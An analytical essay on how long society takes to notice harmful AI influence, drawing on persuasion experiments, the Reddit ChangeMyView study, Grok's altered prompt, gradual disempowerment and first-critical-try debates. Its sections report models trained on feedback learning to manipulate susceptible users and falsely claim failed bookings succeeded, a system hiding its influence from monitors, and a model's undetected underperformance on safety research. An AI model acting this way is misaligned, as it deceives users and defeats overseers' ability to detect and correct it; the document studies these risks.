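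Google DeepMind ran a much larger test on its Gemini 3 Pro model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of moving them towards one option and instructions not to deceive them or invent facts. Others talked to one with the same goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one option.

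The table covers participants who initially opposed the promoted option. It shows the share who switched sides, calculated from the published counts.

| Topic | Cards | Chatbot with hidden goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Because the cards were one-sided too, these figures measure how much a chatbot adds to ordinary one-sided material, not its total effect. In the supplement results, a chatbot without instructions to manipulate did no better than the cards at changing minds, and it was worse at strengthening preferences that people already had.

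Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot had given a "balanced and objective perspective", but not whether it had influenced them. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), participants discussing public policy gave an average of 3.7 when the chatbot had only a hidden goal and 3.5 when it was also instructed to manipulate them. Investors gave similar answers. Both groups therefore leaned towards calling the chatbot balanced, although it was steering them. In the studies about supplements, the averages were about 2.5 and the chatbot was least persuasive. We can't conclude from only three topics that suspicion protected people, particularly since participants in the supplement studies also found the chatbot repetitive and less knowledgeable.

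How often the chatbot used manipulative language was a poor guide to how much it influenced people. In the policy studies, an automated rater found manipulative tactics in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. People changed sides about equally often in both conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion. A monitor that counted manipulative phrases would have rated the first chatbot more than three times as manipulative as the second, though they had almost the same effect on beliefs.

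### Two public cases: Reddit and Grok

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with millions of members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Unlike laboratory participants, the people in this experiment did not know they were in a study. A poster whose mind has changed can award the commenter a "delta". Some comments used invented identities, including that of a rape survivor. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

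The forum's members learned of the experiment only because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators told the members on 26 April, about five months after the comments began. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user had said they suspected that an AI was writing the comments.

The draft also reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the usual human rate. This claim deserves much less weight than the failure to detect the accounts. After protests from the moderators and a threat of legal action from Reddit, the researchers said they would not publish, so the analysis has not been peer reviewed. The human rate came from ordinary commenters, and the researchers did not randomly assign posters to hear from a person or an AI. Some commenters write a quick reply and leave, which would lower the human average.

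People who awarded deltas knew that their minds had changed, but they were wrong about who had changed them and why. Several of the comments relied on invented personal experiences. The case also qualifies what we said about private conversations. These comments were all public, so any reader could have compared them, but nobody had a reason to because arguments are normal in a debate forum.

By contrast, when Grok's behaviour changed a few weeks later, people noticed within hours. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects, such as baseball. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt early on 14 May, and it promised to publish its prompts in future.

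Grok's replies were public, like the Reddit comments, and users could share them, as with the flattering GPT-4o update, but they were plainly off the subject. If the change had affected only answers to questions about South Africa in private chats, each user would have seen a contentious but relevant reply. Some would have objected, but few would have had reason to think that anyone had altered the model the day before. The quick discovery of Grok's remarks is therefore evidence of how long clumsy influence goes unnoticed, but only weak evidence about influence that stays on the subject.

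### How far can a chatbot move someone, and for how long?

The largest effects come from chatbots that are openly trying to persuade. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and the right instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both had larger effects than making the model larger or tailoring its arguments to the individual. The models persuaded by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

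The same research group then compared AI with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The four experiments had 6,923 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. From the change in these ratings, the team subtracted the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

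AI shifted people's views by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters did worse than the AI even though they had helped choose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

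The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Most people also want long, detailed and prompt answers from a chatbot, so the most persuasive style gives users little reason for suspicion.

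Participants also didn't notice when the information was wrong. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was barely correlated with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling that they had learned something as accurate claims were. These experiments show that people were poor judges of whether their partner's case was sound, but not that they were unaware of being persuaded. The partner was plainly making a case, and nobody asked participants whether they were aware of being persuaded.

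Most of the effect then faded. In September 2026 the team surveyed 2,782 of the political participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3). Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, while professional fundraisers had raised them by about 7 pence. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

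The effect shrank by 85%, from 13 points to two on a 100-point scale, which is reassuring about any single conversation. But the remaining two-point shift is more like the diffuse influence we are concerned with than the original 13-point shift was. Nobody would notice so small a change in their own opinion, and researchers only just detected it with thousands of participants and a randomised comparison.

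Fading also matters less if the influence is continuous. Suppose that a chatbot shifts someone's opinion by a small amount E each month, and that a fraction r of any shift survives from one month to the next. If the shifts simply add up, the total approaches:

E + Er + Er² + … = E / (1 − r)

A fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 in ten months, at a constant rate, implies that r is about 0.83. The total would then level off at nearly six times E, so a nudge of half a point a month would eventually keep someone's opinion almost three points from where it would otherwise be. Both assumptions are doubtful. Changes in opinion probably fade fastest soon after a conversation, and hearing a similar argument for the tenth time probably adds less than the first. Hackenburg and Wagner's team lists the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future work. The calculation is also somewhat reassuring,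 because under these assumptions the influence stops growing within a year or two and fades once the nudges stop.

### The sceptical case

Many researchers think that fears of mass persuasion are exaggerated. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are rather good at rejecting messages that conflict with their beliefs or come from sources they don't trust. He thinks propaganda and advertising mostly fail, and that when they seem to succeed, it is usually by telling people what they were already inclined to think. Field experiments on American elections support his view. In a 2018 analysis of 49 such experiments, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that the average effect of campaign contact on general-election votes was about zero.

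Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue similarly about AI in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay on elections. They argue that making persuasive text cheaper does not give more reading time to voters, who meet it alongside news, friends and rival campaigns. Experiments by Argyle, Busby and colleagues in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) support part of this view. Messages an AI had tailored to the reader, and messages designed to make people think through an issue in conversation, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

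The newer experiments weaken the claim that AI's effects are small even at first. One conversation shifted views by fourteen points, a large effect and more than people with years of practice at persuasion could achieve. The gain came from the volume of information, so the disappointing results of personalised messages are not evidence against it.

They also weaken the claim that people are vigilant, although the evidence is mixed. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer 33% of the time. Mercier could fairly reply that they kept it 67% of the time, which is about what a cautious person might do with an unfamiliar adviser. His account also predicts that people should resist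 a chatbot once they think it is politically biased, and they do. But this kind of vigilance depends on people suspecting a bias, and most users of the writing assistants thought they were getting balanced help. They did not become more resistant when the researchers told them about the bias.

The sceptics have mostly been right about how long the influence lasts. One conversation with the most persuasive systems available has only a small effect after several months. People noticed the influence of writing assistants least, but those experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody yet knows whether that influence lasts.

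Exposure is a harder question. Hackenburg and Wagner's team accepts that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness, and that it is hard to get people to sustain a 14-minute conversation without paying them. A political campaign that bought a persuasive chatbot would still have to find people willing to talk to it. This is much less of a problem for an assistant that people already use. Many users already discuss politics with general-purpose chatbots, and a writing assistant needs no attention beyond what the writer already gives the page. The poor record of campaigns comes from strangers interrupting people to ask for something, so we would not use it to predict the effect of a tool that people choose to open.

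None of the experiments tested the effect of competing messages. Each gave participants one persuader and then measured their opinions, usually within minutes. In ordinary life, a user who drifts towards a chatbot's view of fracking will also hear from colleagues, newspapers and politicians who disagree, and much of the drift may disappear. Competing sources protect people best when they err in different directions. If the leading assistants lean the same way on an issue, as *IssueBench* suggests they sometimes do, switching between them will not correct the lean, and colleagues and newspapers that use the same assistants will correct it less than they used to.

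## What changes when the system is more capable or misaligned?

Nobody designed chatbots to cause delusions, and researchers told the assistants in the persuasion experiments to take a side. More capable AI could influence people in ways that don't closely resemble either case. A society could drift because it relies on systems that pursue slightly wrong goals. A model could learn from feedback to mislead only the users who reward it for doing so. A misaligned system could try to change people's minds without being discovered. Each would leave different evidence, so the slow detection of chatbot harms is a better guide to some than to others.

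### Drift that nobody intends

In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice is harder, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. Similarly, a survey can record how satisfied people say they are, but not how well their lives are going. The measurable quantity is a proxy for what people actually want. Machine learning is very good at optimizing for proxies because it can try far more strategies than people can.

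Proxies look good at first because improving them often does help. Suppose users' ratings of an assistant depend equally on its usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently from version to version, each following a bell curve. A company that tests 10 versions and keeps the highest-rated can expect it to be about 1.1 standard deviations above average in both usefulness and flattery. With 1,000 versions, both figures rise to about 2.3. Users who say the new assistant is more useful are right, so it is hard to identify the version where things went wrong. If usefulness has a ceiling and flattery doesn't, further testing will mostly increase flattery, and the ratings will keep rising.

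Good results then lead people to rely on the systems. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that a firm whose AI makes faster and better decisions than its managers has an incentive to let the AI decide, and that firms which insist on close human oversight will tend to lose business to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rival states. People may also come to rely on AI for companionship, since it can offer more patience and affection than most can easily find elsewhere.

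This reliance matters because institutions serve people partly out of need. People influence the economy, culture and the state deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because businesses need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of GDP for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, businesses and governments could neglect people with much less harm to themselves. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily.

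Meanwhile, people become less able to correct problems. Christiano expects them to fix early problems by noticing that a proxy has gone wrong, choosing a better one and restricting the worst abuses. As the systems become more complicated, people can no longer work out the fixes themselves, so they leave that to AI as well and judge it by results they can measure. Other remedies also become less effective. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work. A government could tax AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

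Eventually people might be unable to reverse course. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this stage to having delegated work to 100 billion employees. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to take it back from them.

Much of this process would be visible. National accounts would show labour's share of GDP falling, and researchers could estimate how much of what people read came from AI. Christiano expects many people to have a vague sense that something has gone wrong. But they might not agree that it was bad, because many would be getting richer, and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals the systems would be pursuing. He thinks there may never be a moment when most people recognise the failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes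 gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent behind it and no single defining event.

Inspecting the AI systems might not settle the question either. Kulveit and colleagues point out that society could drift even if each system followed its instructions exactly, so a developer who read every transcript might find nothing wrong. Researchers also lack an outside standard for measuring how well a whole economy or culture serves people.

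Gradual drift would differ greatly from chatbot delusions because people would disagree about whether the change is bad. Few people who learned of the delusion cases thought the delusions were good for the users, so the main task was to discover the pattern and its cause. People might notice gradual drift early and still argue for decades about whether it was harmful. The detection lag would continue throughout that argument, because it ends only when people able to act recognise the harm.

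As AI becomes more capable, its influence could also change faster than people learn to handle it. Kulveit and colleagues use the term cultural "antibodies" for the defences a society slowly develops against a new technology, such as awareness of spam and social media addiction. They worry that AI will leave less time for these to form. Chatbots already change faster than researchers can study them. The Danish study of psychiatric records covered patients up to June 2025, and its results appeared that November, three months after GPT-4o stopped being ChatGPT's default model. If AI speeds up the release of new models more than research on their users, studies will increasingly describe models that few people still use.

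### Would people let it happen?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) doubts that people would fail to respond to a gradual danger. He argues that a sudden takeover might be unstoppable by the time anyone saw it, but a gradual one gives people time to study it as it develops. They could then respond with more knowledge and better AI than they have today.

This is a good reason to expect that people would eventually understand the problem, but a weaker reason to expect them to do so in time, because they would come to rely more on AI over the same years.

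Davidson also expects the leaders of the main countries and AI companies to hear about the danger from their own AI advisers. There are only a few dozen of these leaders, and they have strong selfish reasons to keep their power. With honest and capable advisers, they could ask whether their current plans would lead them to lose it. In an interview by Rob Wiblin, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* researchers replied that competition would still produce a race to the bottom even if everyone's personal AI were perfectly aligned with them. A leader who received a clear warning might still refuse to slow down alone. This explains why leaders might not act on a warning, but it does little to show that they wouldn't get one. Davidson's argument about detection therefore holds up fairly well, provided that the advisers are honest and the leaders ask.

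He also suggests how ordinary people might notice. If AI exploited some people's weaknesses, they would visibly do worse than others, and everyone else would copy those who were flourishing. This could work for compulsive chatbot use, where friends can see that someone has lost sleep or a job. It would not work if AI affected nearly everyone to a similar degree, because few unaffected people would be left for comparison, or if it changed opinions without making anyone visibly better or worse off. AI could also change people's idea of flourishing, and they might then copy the wrong people.

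Davidson generally thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve either misaligned AI or a small group that gains power at everyone else's expense. He guesses that all humans losing power despite technically aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He describes his notes as very rough, so the exact ratio means little. The dispute also depends on what "aligned" means, because an assistant could do everything its users asked and still, over several years, change what they asked for.

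Davidson tried to construct the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, people come to prefer assistants that play down the long-term danger. These assistants are increasingly accurate about things users can check, but misleading about the future. Rigorous studies show that they reason worse, but most people ignore the studies or take the warnings as an attack on their status. Researchers would have detected the problem without persuading many people that it was real. This is plausible, because participants in the writing-assistant experiments kept their shifted opinions even after researchers told them about the bias.

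In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out social conflict. He says Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that increases the danger, and neglect the opposition people are likely to organise. People respond to what they believe is happening, so they might turn against AI before its measurable effects are large.

Jedlička is probably right that a transformation on this scale would cause public alarm. But his example of a self-fulfilling belief shows why alarm is an unreliable sign of harm. If customers believe that a bank is about to fail, their withdrawals can destroy it even if its finances were sound. Public alarm about AI could likewise be intense but have little connection with the harm AI was doing. People might fight bitterly over job losses while paying no attention to a slow change in their country's values. Christiano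 similarly predicts popular pushes for reform that are mostly not well directed.

### A model that learns whom to mislead

A model can also learn to harm a few users while treating everyone else well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models to please simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on this feedback, and they stopped when user satisfaction no longer rose.

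The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, but the team generated 128,000 different openings for them. They covered four situations:

- A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs.
- A user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this.
- A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking.
- A user asks about a politically contentious subject.

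When all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, the model learned within a few rounds to give them. It encouraged drug use and violence, and agreed with political views, however extreme. It often told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

The team then made the therapy test more realistic by making only some users susceptible. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful behaviour. The other users were independent and preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. Treating the two groups differently earned the most approval overall. Williams and colleagues report that the result did not depend on telling the chatbot that the susceptible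 users were gullible.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly missed the change. The trained models often scored about the same as before, and when 2% of users had been susceptible, their scores did not change at all. This makes sense if the test questions lacked whatever the model had learned to associate with susceptible users.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did not reduce the harm much, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about its success and began to discourage people from making the trip, which an observer would find harder to recognise as a fault.

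Selective harm is also hard to detect in population averages. Suppose a model raises some harmful outcome from 50% to 60% among a susceptible 2% of users and has no effect on the rest. By the sample-size rule used earlier, a researcher who knows which users are susceptible needs 400 of them in each group. Without that knowledge, the researcher has to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points among all users, which takes a million people in each group.

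Users would also have trouble checking one another's reports. People recognised the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update because they were all getting it. If a model misled only susceptible users, anyone who tried to reproduce a disturbing conversation might get a sensible answer and conclude that the person who posted it had provoked or invented it.

The developer would be better placed than outsiders to find the problem. In the experiment, models acting as judges could recognise overtly harmful replies, although they sometimes missed subtle ones. This check requires conversations like those used in training, which outsiders usually don't have. A developer could also search transcripts for signs of dependence and compare how the model treats dependent users with how it treats others. Relatives or doctors might also notice some severe cases, as they did with delusions.

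It is uncertain how far these results apply to products in use. The experiments involved no real users, and the models were small by today's standards, although the team found similar behaviour in several of Google's Gemma-2 models. Later evidence supports one of the assumptions, that some real users reward replies that harm them. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, people who had adopted a false belief tended to rate the conversation above average.

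But a developer does not have to train directly on such ratings. The Anthropic preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not make disempowering replies more common. OpenAI did train on thumbs-up data in early 2025, but the resulting model flattered everyone. Neither case shows a deployed model singling out susceptible users. Together they suggest that the danger depends heavily on what a developer rewards.

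### A system that tries to avoid discovery

Chatbot-related delusions were easier to investigate because the chatbots did not try to hide their role. They wrote openly about spirits and secret missions in conversations that users kept and sometimes posted. In *AI-Induced Psychosis* (2025), a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that current models don't appear to be strategic about causing psychosis. When ChatGPT gains influence over a wealthy investor, for example, it does not try to persuade him to pay vulnerable people to use it more.

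Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the gap between what models can explain and what they do. A chatbot can explain why flattering someone on the edge of psychosis is dangerous, and then flatter such a person for weeks. They ask readers to imagine a man who treats his friends this way. They argue that people should hesitate to give him great power, even if his friends were already vulnerable and most of his other conversations were harmless. This argument avoids much of the attribution problem because it relies on how the model behaved and doesn't require proof that the model caused anyone's illness.

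They expect companies to reduce chatbot psychosis eventually, but doubt that this will remove the underlying cause. They think training gives models goals that only roughly match what developers intended, and that further training can suppress one visible symptom while others appear. This might continue until a model is capable enough to fake the behaviour its developers want in order to gain more freedom.

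The evidence fits this account, but it also fits a less worrying one. Before OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, it had instructed the model to match the user's "vibe" in every conversation. It then told the model to avoid flattery instead, yet less extreme sycophancy continued for months. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. The company may have dealt with the cause or only with the symptom. If sycophancy came from rewarding replies that users liked, a better reward should largely remove it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, developers should keep finding strange new behaviour in areas where they have not yet trained against it.

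Even someone who rejects their explanation can accept a narrower argument about delay. People took between weeks and years to recognise a harm that no system was trying to hide. A system trying to influence people undetected would have reason to avoid causing the bizarre claims and hospital admissions that drew attention to the delusions. If people searched no harder than before, we should expect them to take at least as long to notice its influence.

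The second part of Christiano's essay gives another reason to expect a long delay. It describes systems that seek influence and at first gain it by being useful and looking harmless. If developers do well at correcting small failures, there may be no medium-sized failure to convince people that the danger is serious. Christiano also argues that to suppress such systems, people need some advantage over them in understanding, which people might lose as the systems improve. Developers may also learn less from a model's written reasoning if it does not reflect how the model reaches its decisions.

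But the lower bound depends on the system being good at hiding. A clumsy attempt could be detected sooner than unintended drift, because evidence of deliberate deception is more alarming and easier to interpret. A clear record of an AI system planning to mislead its users would be harder to dispute than a claim that a slow change in culture is harmful, and it would give investigators a reason to re-examine old conversations.

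Even if the system made each conversation look innocent, a large enough randomised comparison could still detect a shift in opinion, provided that researchers measured the right opinion.

### How capable AI could shorten the lag

More capable models can help people look for harm, as they did in Anthropic's study of disempowerment. When a harm is unintended, no system is trying to mislead the monitor, so a better monitor should find more of it, as long as someone has told it what to look for.

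Better monitoring is less dependable against a system that is trying to avoid discovery, because the monitor may share the system's faults or be easier to fool than its developers realise. OpenAI's monitors missed GPT-6 Astra's underperformance on safety research, which may not have been deliberate. Davidson expects one of two extremes. If AI systems are aligned enough to help with alignment research, each generation could help make the next more trustworthy. If they are too misaligned to help honestly, people might get little help from them. Greater capability would then shorten the detection lag a lot in the first case and might lengthen it in the second.

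Rival models can also contradict one another. Allan Brooks fell into a delusional state while talking to one chatbot, and recovered partly by asking another for its opinion. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the second chatbot quickly identified the first one's claims as baseless. But journalists at The New York Times found in tests that the second chatbot could also be drawn into delusional conversations.

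The second chatbot probably helped because it had no long history of agreement with Brooks. A new conversation with another model is therefore a useful check, even if neither model is reliable in long conversations. However, Brooks had to think of asking, and he asked about claims that another system could identify as baseless. Someone whose view of a tax policy has shifted slightly has less reason to seek a second opinion, and a reasonable-sounding answer would not show that the first chatbot had influenced them.

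Companies can use rival models more systematically by having them review conversations without telling them which model produced each one. Disagreements would help people decide which conversations to investigate, but would not establish which model was right. Agreement would be reassuring only if the models had different weaknesses.

Past harms have also made doctors, researchers and developers more alert. If another chatbot update caused a wave of delusions, people would probably connect the cases faster than they did the first time. The opposition that Jedlička expects could make them more alert still by turning AI's effects into a political issue.

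This attention may not carry over to other harms. A company that tests for psychosis will not learn from those tests whether its model is changing users' political opinions.

### Which differences matter most?

Influence by more capable AI could take longer to detect than the chatbot harms did if it produces no severe or strange cases, affects only selected users, or comes from a system that avoids discovery. Disagreement about whether the change is bad could also add to the delay. Observers now have better tools and more reason to use them, but these advantages shorten the delay most when observers already know what they are looking for.

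A repeat of the chatbot delusions should therefore be noticed sooner than the first wave was. Unintended drift could also be measured sooner, but people might take much longer to agree that it was harmful. How quickly selective harm was noticed would depend heavily on whether developers compared how their models treated different users.

How soon people notice deliberate influence depends on whether systems get better at hiding it before monitors get better at finding it. If they do, noticing it would take longer than the years it took to recognise chatbot delusions, but if monitors stay ahead, it might take less time. We can't predict from the chatbot cases which will happen, because no system was trying to hide its influence and hardly anyone was looking for it.

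## What does the lag imply about second chances?

A slow response to a failure harms people in the meantime, but a society can usually recover if it still has time to correct the failure. A second chance is an opportunity to notice a failure, understand it and correct it before its effects become irreversible. Society had one with chatbot delusions, and OpenAI replaced the model involved in many of the reported cases. AI researchers disagree about whether people will still get second chances once AI is much more capable, and the slow response to chatbot delusions gives both sides some evidence.

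### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the pessimistic case about second chances with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* in 2022. In ordinary science, researchers can try again after a wrong guess. Yudkowsky thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people could work out how to make very powerful AI safe. But he expects a misaligned system above some level of capability to kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again. He therefore thinks people have to succeed on the "first critical try", the first time an AI system is able to take control irreversibly.

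Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts they will learn enough. Developers can't train a dangerous system by letting it make fatal mistakes, so methods that worked on safe systems have to carry over to dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear until a system is dangerous, and others may come back after seeming to be fixed. Researchers could try to produce these problems early in a laboratory. For this to be enough, they would have to predict which problems to produce, succeed in producing them, and find solutions that also worked on the real ones.

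Paul Christiano replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but he expects people to learn a lot from experiments and smaller failures beforehand. For example, researchers can study models that fake good behaviour long before such a model could take over. The other problems hardly matter unless they solve this one, and solving it would let them study whatever the faking was hiding. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as capability rises, so their methods would not have to keep working across one enormous jump in capability.

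Christiano is less optimistic about institutions. He argues that people often settle technical disagreements only after they see something fail, and that companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment. No one may therefore have to solve it until it is too late, and there may be no "fire alarm" that convinces everybody. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder. The chatbot case is mostly evidence about institutions, so it bears on the part of the dispute where he and Yudkowsky are closest.

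Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) that gradual progress gives people more than one chance. He pictures a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last, so that developers only have to apply what they learned from the first *n* models to the next one, rather than leap from a harmless assistant to a superintelligence. He expects accidents to grow visibly along the way.

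One commenter on Barak's essay argues that gradual progress does not remove the problem, because at some point a failure still kills the people who would have learned from it. Another describes how gradual progress could mislead researchers. Suppose models above a certain capability can reliably hide bad intentions, but only much more capable models could take over. Every model between those two levels would look safe, and researchers could study dishonest behaviour only in models too weak to hide it.

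In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith points out that a critical try is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water would not get to learn from the mistake if it contained a deadly poison, but that is unlikely enough that drinking is still reasonable. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough. So the dispute is largely about whether weak AI systems are similar enough to strong ones to practise on. Commenters reached much the same view in 2026 when discussing *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky's restatement of his argument. Several of them thought the real question was whether people would learn enough in time, since nobody serious claimed they would learn nothing.

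OpenAI has built this kind of learning into its strategy. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), it says it once imagined AGI arriving in a single moment and now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It therefore tries to make the next system safe by releasing the current one, seeing what goes wrong and giving society time to adapt, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The failures it is concerned about include shifts in dominant values and AI that influences people to act as they otherwise wouldn't. It concedes that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

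Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post subtly favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Diffuse influence would almost never meet that standard. Rofecoxib stayed on sale for five years without meeting it, even though a drug regulator had far better records of heart attacks than anyone has of changing opinions.

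### The condition for a second chance

A second chance requires a timely warning, in the sense used earlier, and also enough time for people to agree that they should act:

time to notice + time to agree and respond < time until the harm becomes irreversible

Agreement matters because people can notice a change and still dispute whether it is bad, or whether AI caused it. A commenter on *Irretrievability* makes a similar point by comparing rates, saying that a system is lost when it goes off course faster than its controllers can correct it. His examples include NASA's Mars Observer, a spacecraft in which vapour built up for 11 months while no sensor detected a problem. The drift was slow, but the rate of correction was zero because nobody knew about the problem.

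It also matters whether people face a critical try or a deadline. Another commenter gives the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can launch several missions to deflect it, they can learn from each one, and the asteroid is only a deadline. If they rely on a shield they can't test until the asteroid arrives, the shield is a critical try. A concealed takeover would be like the shield case. Diffuse influence is closer to a deadline, except that people may not know that it has begun or when the deadline is.

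The condition is harder to meet if the first correction fails. Suppose people take 18 months to notice a harm and five months to respond, and that only their third attempt works. If they can tell at once whether an attempt has worked, they need 18 + 3 × 5 = 33 months. But if they take another 18 months to discover each failure, they need 3 × (18 + 5) = 69 months, or almost six years. These numbers are only illustrative, and people should notice a known problem faster. Still, an early fix that appears to work can prolong a diffuse harm, because people may not check whether it did.

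### What each side can claim from the chatbot case

The condition held for society as a whole, but not for the people who died, who got no second chance. OpenAI took about five months to make a less sycophantic model the default, counting from March 2025, when the puzzling emails reached its leaders. Østergaard's editorial had appeared about 19 months before those emails, and its warning had little effect in that time. Even over the full two years or so, ChatGPT was not about to do anything irreversible to society.

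Supporters of iterative deployment can fairly say that the harm came to light because people used the product, and that this happened while models were still too weak to do much worse. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update had not measured sycophancy, and a few more months of testing before release might not have revealed delusions that developed over hundreds of hours of conversation. OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies, the kind of learning Christiano and Barak expect.

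Pessimists can reply that the learning was slow and incomplete even under unusually good conditions. No chatbot was trying to hide anything, the bad publicity gave OpenAI a strong reason to act, and its staff could read the conversations. Yet its first correction restored a version that was also sycophantic. On the web page accompanying *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an essay by Kaj Sotala showing that in July 2025 it was still easy to get AI models to encourage psychotic ideas. They also say that ChatGPT was still obsequious on 19 August, after GPT-5's release. Their main point is that a company kept trying for months to change a model's behaviour and did not fully succeed.

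In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 more than halved sycophantic replies, and later updates improved replies in sensitive conversations. We think newer models are probably safer for users' mental health, but we can't say by how much because the company did not report whether fewer users became ill.

Further improvement would not settle the dispute either, because both sides predicted it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to suppress chatbot psychosis eventually and then meet other strange behaviour. Christiano's view is compatible with a messy correction that takes months. A better test is whether the lessons from this harm help developers catch a different kind earlier. The 2026 agent incidents are discouraging, since OpenAI staff saw several warning signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and carried on testing. However, those incidents involved hacking, so they are better evidence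 of how the company handles alarms than of whether it could detect influence.

Lawfare's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The chatbot case partly answers that question for one harm. People noticed late, argued about the cause, and corrected some of the problem while using the same company's products more than ever.

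### How much changes during the lag?

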